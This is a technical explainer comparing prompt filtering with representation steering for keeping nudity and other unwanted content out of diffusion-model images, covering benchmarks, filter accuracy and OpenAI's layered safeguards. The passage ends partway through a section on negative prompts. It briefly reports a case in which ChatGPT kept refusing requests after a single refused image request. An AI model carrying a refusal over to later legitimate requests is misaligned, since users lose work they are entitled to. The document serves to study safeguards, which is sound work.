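# Steering the internal representations of image diffusion models to remove nudity and other unwanted content, compared with prompt filtering

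## How a prompt becomes an image, and where unwanted content can be stopped

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that makes a picture from a written description, called the prompt. It starts with random noise and removes the noise in small steps, guided by the prompt, until an image remains. Most research in this field uses Stable Diffusion, a family of openly released models trained on more than 2.3 billion captioned images scraped from the web. Those images included sexual and otherwise inappropriate material, and Schramowski, Brack and colleagues showed in *Safe Latent Diffusion* that the model reproduces such material, sometimes for users who never asked for it.

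Developers can try to stop unwanted content in two broad ways. The first is to put filters around the model. A prompt filter checks the text of a request before any image exists, and an output filter checks the finished image. The second, representation steering, changes the model's computation while the image is forming, so that the same request leads to a different image. Comparing the two approaches requires knowing what the model computes between the prompt and the image.

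### From text to pixels

A user prompt that begins "the four horsewomen of the apocalypse, painting" mentions neither nudity nor violence. Schramowski and colleagues print it with two other user prompts, and between 20% and 80% of the images Stable Diffusion made from each of the three were inappropriate.

The prompt first goes through a text encoder. Stable Diffusion takes its encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks trained on 400 million image-caption pairs to give matching images and texts similar vectors. The encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns one vector for each. Together these vectors form the text embedding, which is the only information about the prompt that the rest of the model receives.

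Meanwhile, the model generates a grid of random numbers that represents an image in compressed form. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced this design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* because denoising full-size images takes a lot of computation, much of it spent on detail that nobody can see. They trained an autoencoder whose first half shrinks an image to a smaller grid, called a latent, and whose second half restores the image from it. The diffusion model works only on latents. In Stable Diffusion, a 512 by 512 pixel image corresponds to a latent of 64 by 64 positions.

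The denoiser does the main work. During training, developers take the latent of a real image, add a known amount of noise ε, and have the network predict the noise they added. A number called the timestep, t, tells the network how noisy its input is. Training minimises the squared error

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \rVert^2\,\right]$$

where $z_t$ is the noisy latent, $c$ the text embedding and $\epsilon_\theta$ the network's prediction. To generate an image, the model runs the process in the other direction. It starts from pure noise, predicts the noise, subtracts a small part of the prediction, and repeats, typically for around 50 steps. The early steps settle the overall composition and the later ones fill in detail, so the moment at which someone interferes matters. Schramowski and colleagues leave the first several steps alone in most of their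 settings for this reason: a late intervention can alter a detail and keep the composition. When the last step is done, the second half of the autoencoder, the decoder, turns the clean latent into pixels in a single pass.

In the original Stable Diffusion models, the denoiser is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the grid in stages and then enlarges it. The numbers passed between its layers are called hidden activations. At any layer, they form a grid with one vector for each position, and each position covers one patch of the final image. A patch is 8 by 8 pixels on the 64-by-64 grid and 64 by 64 pixels on the coarsest grid, which is 8 by 8.

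The prompt reaches these patches through cross-attention. *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) describes cross-attention layers in Stable Diffusion at resolutions of 64, 32, 16 and 8, so text influences both fine and coarse structure. Each layer computes

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The queries Q come from the image patches, and the keys K and values V come from the text embedding. The layer compares a patch's query with every token's key, and the softmax turns the results into weights that sum to one. The vectors' length, $d$, is used only to keep the numbers in a workable range. The layer then passes the patch a weighted sum of the tokens' values. If most of a patch's weight is on "horsewomen", it receives mostly the text embedding's information about horsewomen.

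One can draw these weights as a map for each word. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) shows such maps for an image of a bear and a bird at successive diffusion steps. It used Imagen, a different model with similar layers. Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues (2025) chose to steer cross-attention layers in their method, *CASteer*, because those layers are the only place where prompt information enters a denoiser of this kind.

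### Guidance

A denoiser that merely receives the prompt tends to follow it loosely. Nearly all text-to-image systems strengthen the prompt's influence with a technique that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, set out. During training they randomly discard the conditioning information for some examples, so that one network learns to predict noise both with and without it. At each generation step the network then makes both predictions, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them:

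$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t)\big]$$

The first term is the prediction without the prompt. The bracket is what the prompt changes, and the guidance scale $s$ multiplies that change.

Suppose that at one position of the latent the network predicts 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it, a difference of 0.3. With $s = 1$ the result is 0.5, the prediction with the prompt. With $s = 3$ it is 0.2 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.1, well above either prediction. Ho and Salimans write the same rule as $(1+w)$ times the prediction with the prompt minus $w$ times the prediction without it. Their $w$ is $s - 1$, so $w = 2$ also gives 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1. Papers use both conventions, so comparing their settings requires knowing which one each paper uses. Stronger guidance makes individual images fit the prompt better but makes the set of images less varied.

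The formula can also be used for safety. The difference between two predictions can push an image towards a description, and a third prediction, made from a description of unwanted content, can push the image away from that content.

### Seven places to intervene

Unwanted content can be stopped before the model exists, while it processes a request, or after it has finished.

| Point on the path | What a developer does there | Name |
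|---|---|---|
| Training data | Removes unwanted images before training | Data filtering |
| Weights | Changes the trained model's parameters permanently | Weight editing |
| Prompt text | Blocks or rewrites the request | Prompt filter |
| Text embedding | Alters the vectors on their way to the denoiser | Text-embedding edit |
| Hidden activations | Removes or adds a concept inside the denoiser | Activation steering |
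| Noise prediction | Pushes each step away from a described concept | Guidance steering |
| Finished image | Withholds a picture that a classifier flags | Output filter |

Deployed services usually use the two filters, according to the survey of defences in *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026). One practical reason is that a filter needs only the input text or the output image, so a company can add it to any model, including one rented from somebody else. Text-embedding edits, activation steering and guidance steering all require access to the model's internals.

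Filtering sexual content out of the training data can reduce nudity in a model's output without eliminating it. The link between data and output is strong. When Schramowski and colleagues searched Stable Diffusion's training data for the 100 images closest to the phrase "japanese body", 90% showed explicit nudity, and the model produced nude images more than 75% of the time when given the same phrase. Across 50 countries, it produced them 35% of the time on average. They also tested Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose makers had filtered sexual content out of the diffusion model's training data but not the text encoder's. It produced fewer nude images, but still more than the older, unfiltered model did with steering switched on. Filtering and steering together worked best. *AEGIS* (2026) adds that data filtering depends on detectors, which miss some unsafe images.

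Schramowski and colleagues also argue against removing all inappropriate material from training data. Their method uses the model's own knowledge of such content to steer away from it, so it would not work on a model without that knowledge. The same is true of every steering method that starts from the model's own representation of a concept.

Weight editing changes the trained model itself. According to *SHIFT* (2026), ESD fine-tunes a model to unlearn a concept, while UCE computes the weight change directly with a closed-form update. In steering experiments, these and related methods such as MACE serve mostly as baselines.

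The remaining interventions divide at one line. A filter decides whether an image gets made or shown. Steering changes which image gets made. When a prompt filter misjudges a harmless request, the user gets nothing; when steering does, the user gets a picture, perhaps with an extra layer of clothing or a face that has changed for no good reason, and may never learn that anything happened. So errors of the two kinds look different and call for different measurements. (A prompt filter that rewrites requests blurs the line somewhat, because it too leads to a different image. It still does all its work on text, before the model has computed anything.)

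*Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) distinguishes concept erasure, which changes the model's internal knowledge, from filters, which leave that knowledge untouched and so can be circumvented. This description of erasure fits weight editing better than steering, which usually leaves the parameters unchanged and alters only what the model computes from them on a given run. Whoever controls the computer can switch off steering, as they can a filter, and recover the original model. People do switch filters off. Stable Diffusion came with an output filter, but Schramowski and colleagues found that the image service lexica.art produced pictures which that filter would have withheld, apparently without restriction. For an open model, only the effects of data filtering and weight editing are built into the downloaded parameters, so steering and filters protect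 a service only if its operator keeps them on.

### Concepts as directions

Activation steering requires finding concepts such as "nudity" or "violence" in the hidden activations. The activation at each patch is a vector of hundreds of numbers, which later layers process largely through dot products that measure how far the vector extends along some direction. A network can therefore use a concept most easily if the concept has its own direction and the vector extends further along it when more of the concept is present. Researchers have found that many networks, including diffusion models, approximately represent concepts this way, though this isn't guaranteed for every concept.

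For example, suppose the direction is (0.6, 0.8), which has length one, and a patch has the activation (2, 1). The dot product is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, so the patch contains two units of the concept. An activation of (0.8, −0.6) gives zero.

Gaintseva and colleagues show the same thing in a real model. They took the average activations for images with a concept, subtracted the average for images without it, and used the difference as the concept's direction. For the cartoon dog Snoopy, they computed the dot product of this direction with the activations at every patch in one cross-attention layer of SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model. In a picture of Snoopy, the values were high at the patches that produced Snoopy and low elsewhere. In pictures of Pikachu and of an ordinary dog, they were low everywhere. This suggests the direction is specific to Snoopy, because a direction for "cartoon"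 or "dog" in general would have produced high values in one of those two pictures.

A concept chosen in advance often has a usable direction, but inferring a concept from a direction is less reliable, and many directions have no obvious name. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) studied the features of an image classifier, found the directions along which generated images differ most from photographs, and tried to describe each as a mixture of 24 photographic concepts. The first direction matched a mixture dominated by "composition simplicity" with a cosine similarity of 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match. The second reached 0.49 and the third 0.17.

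### Measuring what gets through

I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts) is the set of prompts that experiments usually use to elicit unwanted content. Schramowski and colleagues chose 26 keywords for seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. For each keyword, they collected the prompts behind up to 250 images on lexica.art, which stores pictures that users have made with Stable Diffusion. After they removed duplicates, 4,703 prompts remained. The set is useful mainly because most of its prompts are implicit. A standard toxicity scorer for text rated only 1.5% of them as toxic, because the search matched keywords against images rather than wording. Gaintseva and colleagues call the prompts adversarial, but nobody wrote them to defeat a safeguard, so good results on I2P don't show that a method can withstand an attack.

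I2P supplies only prompts, so nudity is usually measured with NudeNet, a detector that finds exposed body parts in images. The NudeNet count is the total number of detections across all images generated from a prompt set. A lower count is better, provided the images are still good. *RASteer* (2026) reports a fall from 612 detections to 13 on I2P after steering. One image can contain several detections, so the count is not the number of images with nudity. It also depends on how confident the detector must be (Gaintseva and colleagues set the threshold at 0.6) and on which classes are included, which range from genitalia to feet and armpits. Schramowski and colleagues counted only exposed genitalia. Results differ even for the same unmodified model: Gaintseva and colleagues found 646 detections for Stable Diffusion 1.4, while *RASteer* reports 612. Counts can be compared within a paper, but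 small differences between papers mean little.

Q16 covers the wider range of content. Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting built this image classifier to help people document datasets, and described it in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets* (2022). They named it after an item in a standard questionnaire, which asks whether a dataset contains anything that might be offensive, insulting, threatening or a cause of anxiety. They tuned CLIP's text inputs on photographs that 2,716 people had rated as morally good or bad, so what the classifier flags as inappropriate depends partly on those ratings and partly on what CLIP had learned from the web.

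Papers report the percentage of images that Q16 flags, often in combination with NudeNet. A lower percentage means less inappropriate content, but only down to a point, because Q16 also flags harmless images. Its makers set it to flag too much rather than too little, which suits a tool whose results a person will check but is awkward in a benchmark. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, the two detectors together flagged 39% of Stable Diffusion's I2P images without any safeguard and 9% under the strongest steering. Schramowski and colleagues estimate that the false-positive rate is also about 9%. A method that scores 9% may therefore have removed nearly all the inappropriate content, and one that scores much lower may have removed harmless content as well.

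*Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) criticizes both detectors for reducing safety to a yes-or-no question. A painted nude in a museum and a pornographic photograph can produce the same detections.

For adversarial prompts, researchers report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce unwanted content despite the safeguard. If 30 of 100 adversarial prompts lead to an image that the detector flags, the rate is 30%. A lower rate means a stronger safeguard against that particular attack. The rate rises when an attacker can try several times per prompt, and any errors the detector makes carry over into it. A low rate against prompts written for a different model is much weaker evidence that a safeguard works than a low rate against an attacker who knows the safeguard and can adapt to it.

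### Measuring what else changes

A model that returned a grey square for every prompt would have a NudeNet count of zero. Three further measures guard against such victories.

The CLIP score measures how well an image fits its text. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) proposed it for judging image captions. CLIP turns the image and the text into vectors, and the score is their cosine similarity, with negative values set to zero and the rest multiplied by 2.5. The multiplication only stretches the scale, because in practice the cosine lies between roughly 0 and 0.4. Papers on steering often seem to leave it out and multiply by 100 instead. For example, Gaintseva and colleagues give 31.34 for unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is consistent with a cosine of about 0.31. A modified model should score high on ordinary prompts, meaning it still draws what users request, and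 low on prompts for the concept being removed. *Safe Latent Diffusion* reports a CLIP distance instead, where lower means a closer fit to the prompt.

FID, the Fréchet Inception distance, compares whole collections of images. It dates from *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). An image classifier called Inception converts every picture in a reference set and a generated set into a list of features. One then computes the mean μ and covariance Σ of each set, and the distance between them:

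$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2\big(\Sigma_r^{1/2}\Sigma_g\Sigma_r^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\right)$$

With a single feature, the distance is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If the feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the reference images, and mean 1 and standard deviation 2 across the generated images, the distance is (1 − 0)² + (2 − 1)² = 2.

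A low FID means that the two collections of images resemble each other, so its interpretation depends on the reference collection. Most papers use COCO, a dataset of captioned everyday photographs, and treat a low value as a sign of realism. Some instead use the unmodified model's own output, so a low value means that steering has changed little. Gaintseva and colleagues use COCO for nudity and the unmodified model's output for Snoopy.

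Even when the reference images are photographs, FID is an unreliable guide to the quality of single images. Lee and Kim ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 on COCO captions and increased the number of denoising steps. An automatic scorer trained on human preferences rated the images higher as the steps increased, but FID got worse. They traced two thirds of the deterioration to one direction in the feature space, which reflected a shift towards tidy pictures of a single subject, whereas COCO photographs tend to be cluttered. Small differences in FID between two steering methods could also have causes unrelated to safety.

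LPIPS, or learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares two images. In this field they are usually pictures that a model makes from the same prompt and the same starting noise, with and without a safeguard. Comparing pixels directly would be inadequate because blurring a photograph changes its look a great deal but its pixel values only a little, as Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) note in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. They collected 484,000 human judgments of similarity and found that the hidden activations of image classifiers matched those judgments far better than older formulas did. To compute LPIPS, as *AEROBLADE* (2024) describes, one passes both images through such a classifier. At several layers, one scales the activations by learned weights, takes the difference between the two images, and averages it over all positions. The LPIPS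 distance is the sum of these averages across the layers.

Identical images have an LPIPS distance of zero, and higher values mean a more visible change. When Gaintseva and colleagues removed Van Gogh's style, they wanted a high distance on Van Gogh prompts and a low one on prompts for other painters, the retained concepts. Of their two variants, the one that removed the style better scored 0.44 on Van Gogh prompts and 0.30 on the others. The prompts for Van Gogh changed more, as intended, but 0.30 is still a substantial change for painters whose styles were meant to be kept. LPIPS measures only how much an image has changed, so the 0.44 does not prove that Van Gogh's style is gone. To check this, they had GPT-4o identify the artist, and it still recognised Van Gogh in a quarter of the images.

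## Prompt filters: how they decide and what they miss

A prompt filter works only from the text of a request, which it can pass on, refuse, or change before passing it on. An output filter can only show the finished picture or withhold it. Stable Diffusion takes seconds to make an image and the quicker prompt filters take milliseconds, so refusing a request at the text stage saves nearly all of the computation. An output filter saves none of it, but it checks the picture itself, which is what people object to.

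Companies disclose little about the filters they run. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) reports that the image services Midjourney and Leonardo.ai appear to block requests that contain words on a banned list, and that OpenAI's DALL·E 3 combined a word list with a language model and an image classifier.

### Four ways to judge a prompt

The simplest filter uses a keyword list and refuses any prompt that contains a listed word. An operator can read the list, explain any refusal and add a word in seconds. But the filter matches spelling, not meaning. A filter that looks for "nude" allows "unclothed", and if it also searches inside longer words, it refuses a prompt for a hillside denuded of trees.

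A filter can use a classifier instead of a list. The classifier is a network trained on prompts labelled safe or unsafe. It uses the text encoder's vectors to estimate the probability that a prompt is harmful, and the filter refuses any prompt that scores above a chosen threshold. Related words have similar vectors, so the classifier can catch a synonym that never appeared in its training data. It is much less reliable on kinds of content missing from that data. For example, Liu and colleagues note that an operator who wants to block the name of a newly elected president has to label new data and retrain the classifier.

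Embedding-distance filters also use an editable list, but they compare meanings. In the simplest version, an encoder produces one vector for the prompt and one for each forbidden concept, and the filter refuses the prompt if its vector is too close to any concept's. This works badly because the prompt's vector mixes everything in the sentence, so the vector for "A man gets murdered" partly represents the man as well as the murder.

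Latent Guard deals with the mixing by adding a small trained network to the image model's own text encoder. The network uses cross-attention, which is also how a denoiser receives the prompt. The query comes from the forbidden concept, and the keys and values come from the prompt's tokens. For the concept "murder", it learns to give "murdered" a large weight and "a", "man" and "gets" very little. The prompt therefore gets a separate embedding for each concept on the list.

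To train it, Liu and colleagues had a language model write prompts around 578 harmful concepts and then a harmless version of each prompt. For example, "a man gets murdered" became "a man gets kissed". Training moves the harmful prompt's embedding towards the concept and the harmless prompt's embedding away from it. Including the harmless prompts in training raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.914 on prompts that used synonyms for the forbidden words. The AUC is the probability that a filter rates a random unsafe prompt as more suspicious than a random safe one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

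The decision rule is short:

$$\text{block the prompt } p \text{ if } D(h_c, h_{p,c}) < \gamma \text{ for any listed concept } c$$

Here $h_c$ is the concept's embedding, $h_{p,c}$ is the prompt's embedding for that concept, and D is the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine similarity. The operator chooses the threshold γ.

Suppose the list contains "nudity", "murder" and "drug use", and a prompt's distances from them are 0.82, 0.35 and 0.67. If γ is 0.5, the filter blocks the prompt because its distance from "murder" is below γ, and one match is enough. Lowering γ to 0.3 would let the prompt through. Raising it to 0.7 would make the prompt match "drug use" as well, and would probably also block many harmless prompts.

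One close match is enough to flag a prompt, so every entry on the list makes the filter more likely both to catch unwanted content and to raise a false alarm. Short lists miss a lot. When Liu and colleagues removed half of the concepts, Latent Guard's accuracy on a collection of prompts called Unsafe Diffusion fell from 79% to 60%. The filter checks a prompt against 578 concepts in about a millisecond, so using a long list adds little delay.

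In the remaining design, a language model judges whether the request is acceptable. The model reads the whole sentence, so it can distinguish a murder from a murder of crows, and nobody has to maintain a list. However, it is slower. The 7-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues tested took 0.383 seconds per prompt, several hundred times as long as Latent Guard. If the model works inside a conversation, its judgement of one request may also carry over to the next. *The Violation State* (DeVilling, 2025) documents a case involving watermarks in which ChatGPT kept refusing requests after it had refused a single image request.

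### Misses and false alarms

A filter can pass an unsafe prompt, which is a miss, or refuse a harmless one, which is a false alarm. Liu and colleagues compared filters on CoPro, a dataset they generated with a language model. Half of the prompts in each test set are unsafe and half are harmless, so a filter that passes everything scores 50%. In the "explicit" set, the unsafe prompts name a concept on the filter's list. The "synonym" set replaces the concept with another word for it, and the "adversarial" set replaces it with text constructed to mislead the encoder. The results below are for 145 concepts that were on the list during the test but not in Latent Guard's training data.

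| Filter | Explicit | Synonym | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 89.5% | 48.2% | 49.4% |
| Plain embedding distance (CLIP) | 67.2% | 57.2% | 53.3% |
| Plain embedding distance (BERT) | 73.9% | 59.4% | 51.2% |
| Language model | 74.6% | 75.7% | 86.2% |
| Latent Guard | 86.7% | 82.4% | 81.9% |

Accuracy counts both misses and false alarms, but any fall in a filter's accuracy across these three sets must come from extra misses. The harmless prompts are the same in every set and each filter keeps its settings, so its false-alarm rate doesn't change. Unsafe prompts make up half of each set, so each lost point of accuracy means the miss rate rose by two points. The keyword list lost 41.3 points of accuracy when synonyms replaced the listed words, so its miss rate rose by about 83 points, and it must have missed at least that share of the synonym prompts. The same change raised Latent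 Guard's miss rate by about 9 points.

The keyword list also refused some harmless prompts. It could not have scored below 50% otherwise, and its score of 48.2% implies that it refused at least 3.6% of the harmless prompts.

Latent Guard's errors on explicit prompts are harder to divide into misses and false alarms. The two rates add up to about 27 points, which could mean 13 and 14, or 25 and 2. The difference matters a great deal to a service. If 1% of 10,000 requests are unsafe and the filter has a miss rate and a false-alarm rate of 13% each, it stops 87 of the 100 unsafe requests but also refuses 1,287 of the 9,900 harmless ones. More than nine in ten of its refusals are mistakes. The proportions in a real service may be quite different, but when most requests are harmless, even a modest false-alarm rate leads to many mistaken refusals.

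Oddly, the language model did better on adversarial prompts than on plain ones, perhaps because garbled text itself looks suspicious. It was a small open model, so its 75% on explicit prompts probably understates what current language models can do.

Latent Guard did less well on prompts written by users than on CoPro's generated sentences. Liu and colleagues also tested the filters on a mixture of I2P, the set of mostly implicit user prompts, and harmless captions from COCO. Latent Guard classified 70% of this mixture correctly, the language model 65% and the keyword list 48.5%. These accuracies are fairly generous because Liu and colleagues retuned the thresholds for this dataset. Latent Guard's AUC was 0.749, compared with 0.944 for explicit prompts about unfamiliar concepts.

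Prompt filters look much better on *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,432 prompts in 14 categories, which range from pornography to company logos. Zhang and colleagues kept only prompts that had produced the intended content in Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX. They then tested several filters with Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older image model, and made two images per prompt. The table gives the share of prompts that got past the filter and led to at least one risky image, so lower is better.

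| Category | No filter | Keyword list | Text classifier | NSFW image classifier | Q16 image classifier | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit pornography | 97.6% | 2.1% | 1.3% | 17.2% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| Borderline pornography | 92.3% | 1.1% | 7.3% | 10.9% | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| Bloody content | 67.6% | 11.6% | 26.1% | 67.0% | 18.0% | 11.2% |
| Logos | 73.7% | 2.3% | 62.7% | 73.7% | 72.0% | 2.3% |
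| Political figures | 91.4% | 17.8% | 30.7% | 91.2% | 75.7% | 17.7% |
| Mean of all 14 categories | 79.0% | 11.9% | 24.7% | 66.2% | 51.0% | 8.9% |

(The paper prints 17.0% as the text classifier's average, but its 14 category results average 24.7%.)

The text classifier is excellent on explicit pornography and nearly useless on logos, as expected given that it was trained to recognise sexual and offensive text. Among the image classifiers, Q16 misses most of the pornography and catches most of the blood, while the classifier for sexual images does the reverse. Together, all four filters block all the pornography in this test but miss about 18% of the prompts about political figures.

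The keyword list's success greatly overstates how well a list written without seeing the prompts would do. Zhang and colleagues found that existing lists didn't cover their categories, so they built one from the benchmark itself. For most categories they took the 20 most frequent risky words in the prompts, and for politicians, brands and cartoon characters they took every name that occurred.

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to rewrite the prompts in their safety benchmark so that the risky meaning was clear. GPT-4o refused to rewrite the pornographic ones, so they had to train another model to do it. They conclude that risk is generally easier to identify in a prompt than in an image. This is unsurprising for prompts edited to be clear, and the weaker results on I2P suggest that it doesn't hold for prompts whose wording gives few signs of risk.

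T2I-RiskyPrompt contains no harmless requests, so a filter that refused everything would get a perfect score. This matters most for the keyword list. A single keyword detected about 90% of the prompts in the bloody content category. If that word is something like "blood", the filter would also refuse a request for a blood donation poster, and the table would not show that error.

### Rewriting the request

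Some systems change a suspicious prompt instead of refusing it, which makes them a borderline case of filtering. *NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces PromptSan, which first estimates the probability that a prompt is harmful, as any text classifier would. If the probability is below a threshold, PromptSan sends the prompt to the image model unchanged.

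If the probability is above the threshold, a version called PromptSan-Modify finds the tokens that contribute most to the classifier's verdict and moves their embeddings in small steps:

$$e_j \leftarrow e_j - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_j}, \qquad L = -\log(1 - P)$$

where $e_j$ is the embedding of one of these tokens, P is the classifier's probability of harm and η sets the size of the step. When P is 0.9, L is about 2.3; when P is 0.1, L is about 0.1. Each step that reduces L therefore makes the prompt look safer to the classifier. Xie and colleagues take ten steps and leave the other tokens alone, so that the image still follows the rest of the request.

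A prompt can pass the text classifier after this treatment and still lead to a harmful image. Partly for this reason, Xie and colleagues made a second version, PromptSan-Suffix, which adds 20 learned vectors to the end of every flagged prompt. They trained these vectors against both the text classifier and an image classifier applied to the resulting pictures. The suffix is also faster to use because all of the optimisation happens beforehand.

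On I2P, the NudeNet count for Stable Diffusion 1.4 fell from 659 to 43 with PromptSan-Modify and to 38 with PromptSan-Suffix. PromptSan changes only the prompts that its classifier flags, so the classifier must have flagged most of the prompts that lead to nudity, although many of those prompts don't mention nudity. Apparently the text features contain hints that a search for offensive wording would miss. The count doesn't measure how many harmless prompts the classifier also flags.

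PromptSan edits text embeddings between the text encoder and the denoiser, and uses a prompt filter to decide when to apply the edit. The name "prompt sanitization" is slightly misleading, because neither version changes the words of the prompt.

Commercial systems differ in whether they rewrite unsafe prompts or refuse them. According to XSafeAI's *A Safety Report*, Google's Nano Banana Pro modifies prompts to make the images safer, while ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 either blocks a request or lets it through, and what gets through tends to be highly toxic or disturbing. Nano Banana Pro gave safe results for 52% of the prompts in the T2ISafety benchmark, and Seedream for 40%. Rewriting may explain Nano Banana Pro's higher score, but the two systems differ in too many other ways to tell.

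### OpenAI's layered filters

ChatGPT's image generator combines several of these designs. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026), language models first check each request against the company's policies and refuse violations before the image model receives anything. A separate safety model, trained to reason about intent and policy from both text and pictures, then examines everything supplied to the image generator, including photographs uploaded for editing. The system also analyses images and prompts together, because an ordinary portrait and an ordinary-sounding instruction can together produce a malicious edit. Finally, the safety model inspects the finished picture and can block it before the user sees it.

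The arrangement seems to have been fairly stable. OpenAI says the safeguards for Images 2.5 have the same foundations as those for Images 2.0, and its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) traces those to Images 1.5.

OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts it had designed to produce forbidden images. Each attempt could end with a safe image, a block, or an unsafe image that reached the user. Images 2.5 comes as two models, Sunburst and Flare.

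| Model | Unsafe image shown, all categories | Sexual prompts: safe image | Sexual prompts: blocked | Sexual prompts: unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 1.09% | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 1.41% | 14.5% | 84.5% | 1.04% |
| Images 2.0 | 1.64% | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% |

The system relies on blocking far more for sexual content than for other categories. Across all categories, Sunburst turned 77% of the prompts into safe images and the system blocked 22%. For sexual prompts, the system blocked 89%. OpenAI doesn't separate blocks made by the checks on the request from those made by the check on the finished image, so we can't tell from these figures how well the prompt filters would work alone.

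The differences between models are too small to support strong conclusions. The percentages for sexual content are consistent with a set of 193 prompts, which would make 0.52%, 1.04% and 2.07% equal to one, two and four images. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference in the share of unsafe images shown.

The rates also don't describe ordinary use. OpenAI notes that the prompts were deliberately challenging and don't reflect how often such requests arise, that the set was fixed, and that the automated labels may contain errors. An attacker who adapts to the system could get past the filters more often than a fixed set of prompts does. Most users are not attackers, and their rate of unsafe images should be far lower. OpenAI doesn't report the rate of false refusals, which is also needed to judge the filters.

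Even small rates matter at this scale. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), which announced the next version in November, says that people create 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. One unsafe image in a million would be 4,000 a week. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for Images 2.6, so the rates above apply to its predecessors.

OpenAI's account of Images 2.5 doesn't mention representation steering. Apart from filtering of the training data, the safeguards it describes against unwanted content all inspect requests or images. OpenAI may still steer its models, since companies disclose little. One possible reason to favor filters is that a prompt filter can keep working when the generator changes, while a steering method made for a particular denoiser would need rebuilding. For example, DALL·E produced images by denoising, but OpenAI (2025) described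 the image generator in GPT-4o as autoregressive, meaning that it produces an image piece by piece.

### The same words, different images

Better language understanding would remove many of the errors above, but not all of them. A prompt filter checks only the prompt, and the image also depends on the model and the starting noise.

Let q be the probability that a given prompt leads to an unsafe image in a given model. If the filter passes the prompt, a share q of the resulting images is unsafe. If the filter refuses, it prevents those images, but it also prevents the harmless ones, which make up a share 1 − q. The filter has to treat every run alike, so the smallest share of runs it can get wrong is

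$$\min(q,\ 1-q)$$

A prompt filter can be right 98% of the time when q is 0.02 or 0.98, but when q is 0.5 it is wrong half the time whether it blocks or allows the prompt, even with an exact estimate of q. An output filter can do better in that case because it checks each image separately.

Intermediate values of q are common. For example, Schramowski and colleagues' prompt about the four horsewomen of the apocalypse had a q between 0.2 and 0.8. This prompt is hard for all four designs to judge. It contains no sexual word for a keyword list to match, and little for a classifier or an embedding filter to detect beyond an ominous noun. A language model might infer that paintings of mythical women often show them undressed, but refusing prompts on such weak evidence would also block many harmless paintings.

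The randomness also complicates measurement. Because of it, Zhang and colleagues generated two images per prompt and counted the prompt as risky if either image was unsafe. If q is 0.5, the chance that at least one of two images is unsafe is 1 − 0.5² = 75%. Their figures are therefore higher than the share of single images that would be unsafe, and a user who generates ten images is even more likely to get an unsafe one.

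The same prompt can also have a different q in each model. Zhang and colleagues ran I2P prompts through eight open models and found that the share of risky images ranged from 22% in HiDream to 57% in Janus-Pro. The gap was wider for their own explicit pornographic prompts, 98% of which led to a risky image in Stable Diffusion 1.4 but only 21% in PixArt, which they suspect has safeguards built into its parameters. A filter tuned for Stable Diffusion 1.4 would therefore refuse many prompts that would produce harmless images in PixArt.

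Medical and art-historical prompts are hard to filter for a different reason. A keyword filter that blocks "breast" refuses "a diagram of breast self-examination for a clinic leaflet" but passes "Botticelli's Birth of Venus with the original colours restored", although both pictures contain nudity. A language model can recognise the medical and artistic contexts, which is probably the best argument for using one. It still can't check who is asking or where the picture will appear. Nor can it predict whether the image model will draw a clinical diagram or a sexual image resembling those that usually accompany the word "breast" in its web training data.

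## Changing the text embedding or the guidance signal

A service with access to its model's internals can respond to a doubtful request by generating an image but altering either the text embedding that enters the denoiser or the noise prediction that leaves it. This gives the service an option besides refusing the request or passing it on unchanged. The operator can turn these methods on or off for each request.

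### Negative prompts

Guidance steering grew out of a feature that many users of Stable Diffusion already know. A negative prompt is a second text that describes what the picture should not contain. Where ordinary guidance starts from the prediction without a prompt, the sampler now starts from the prediction for the unwanted text, $c_-$:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_-) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_-)\big]$$

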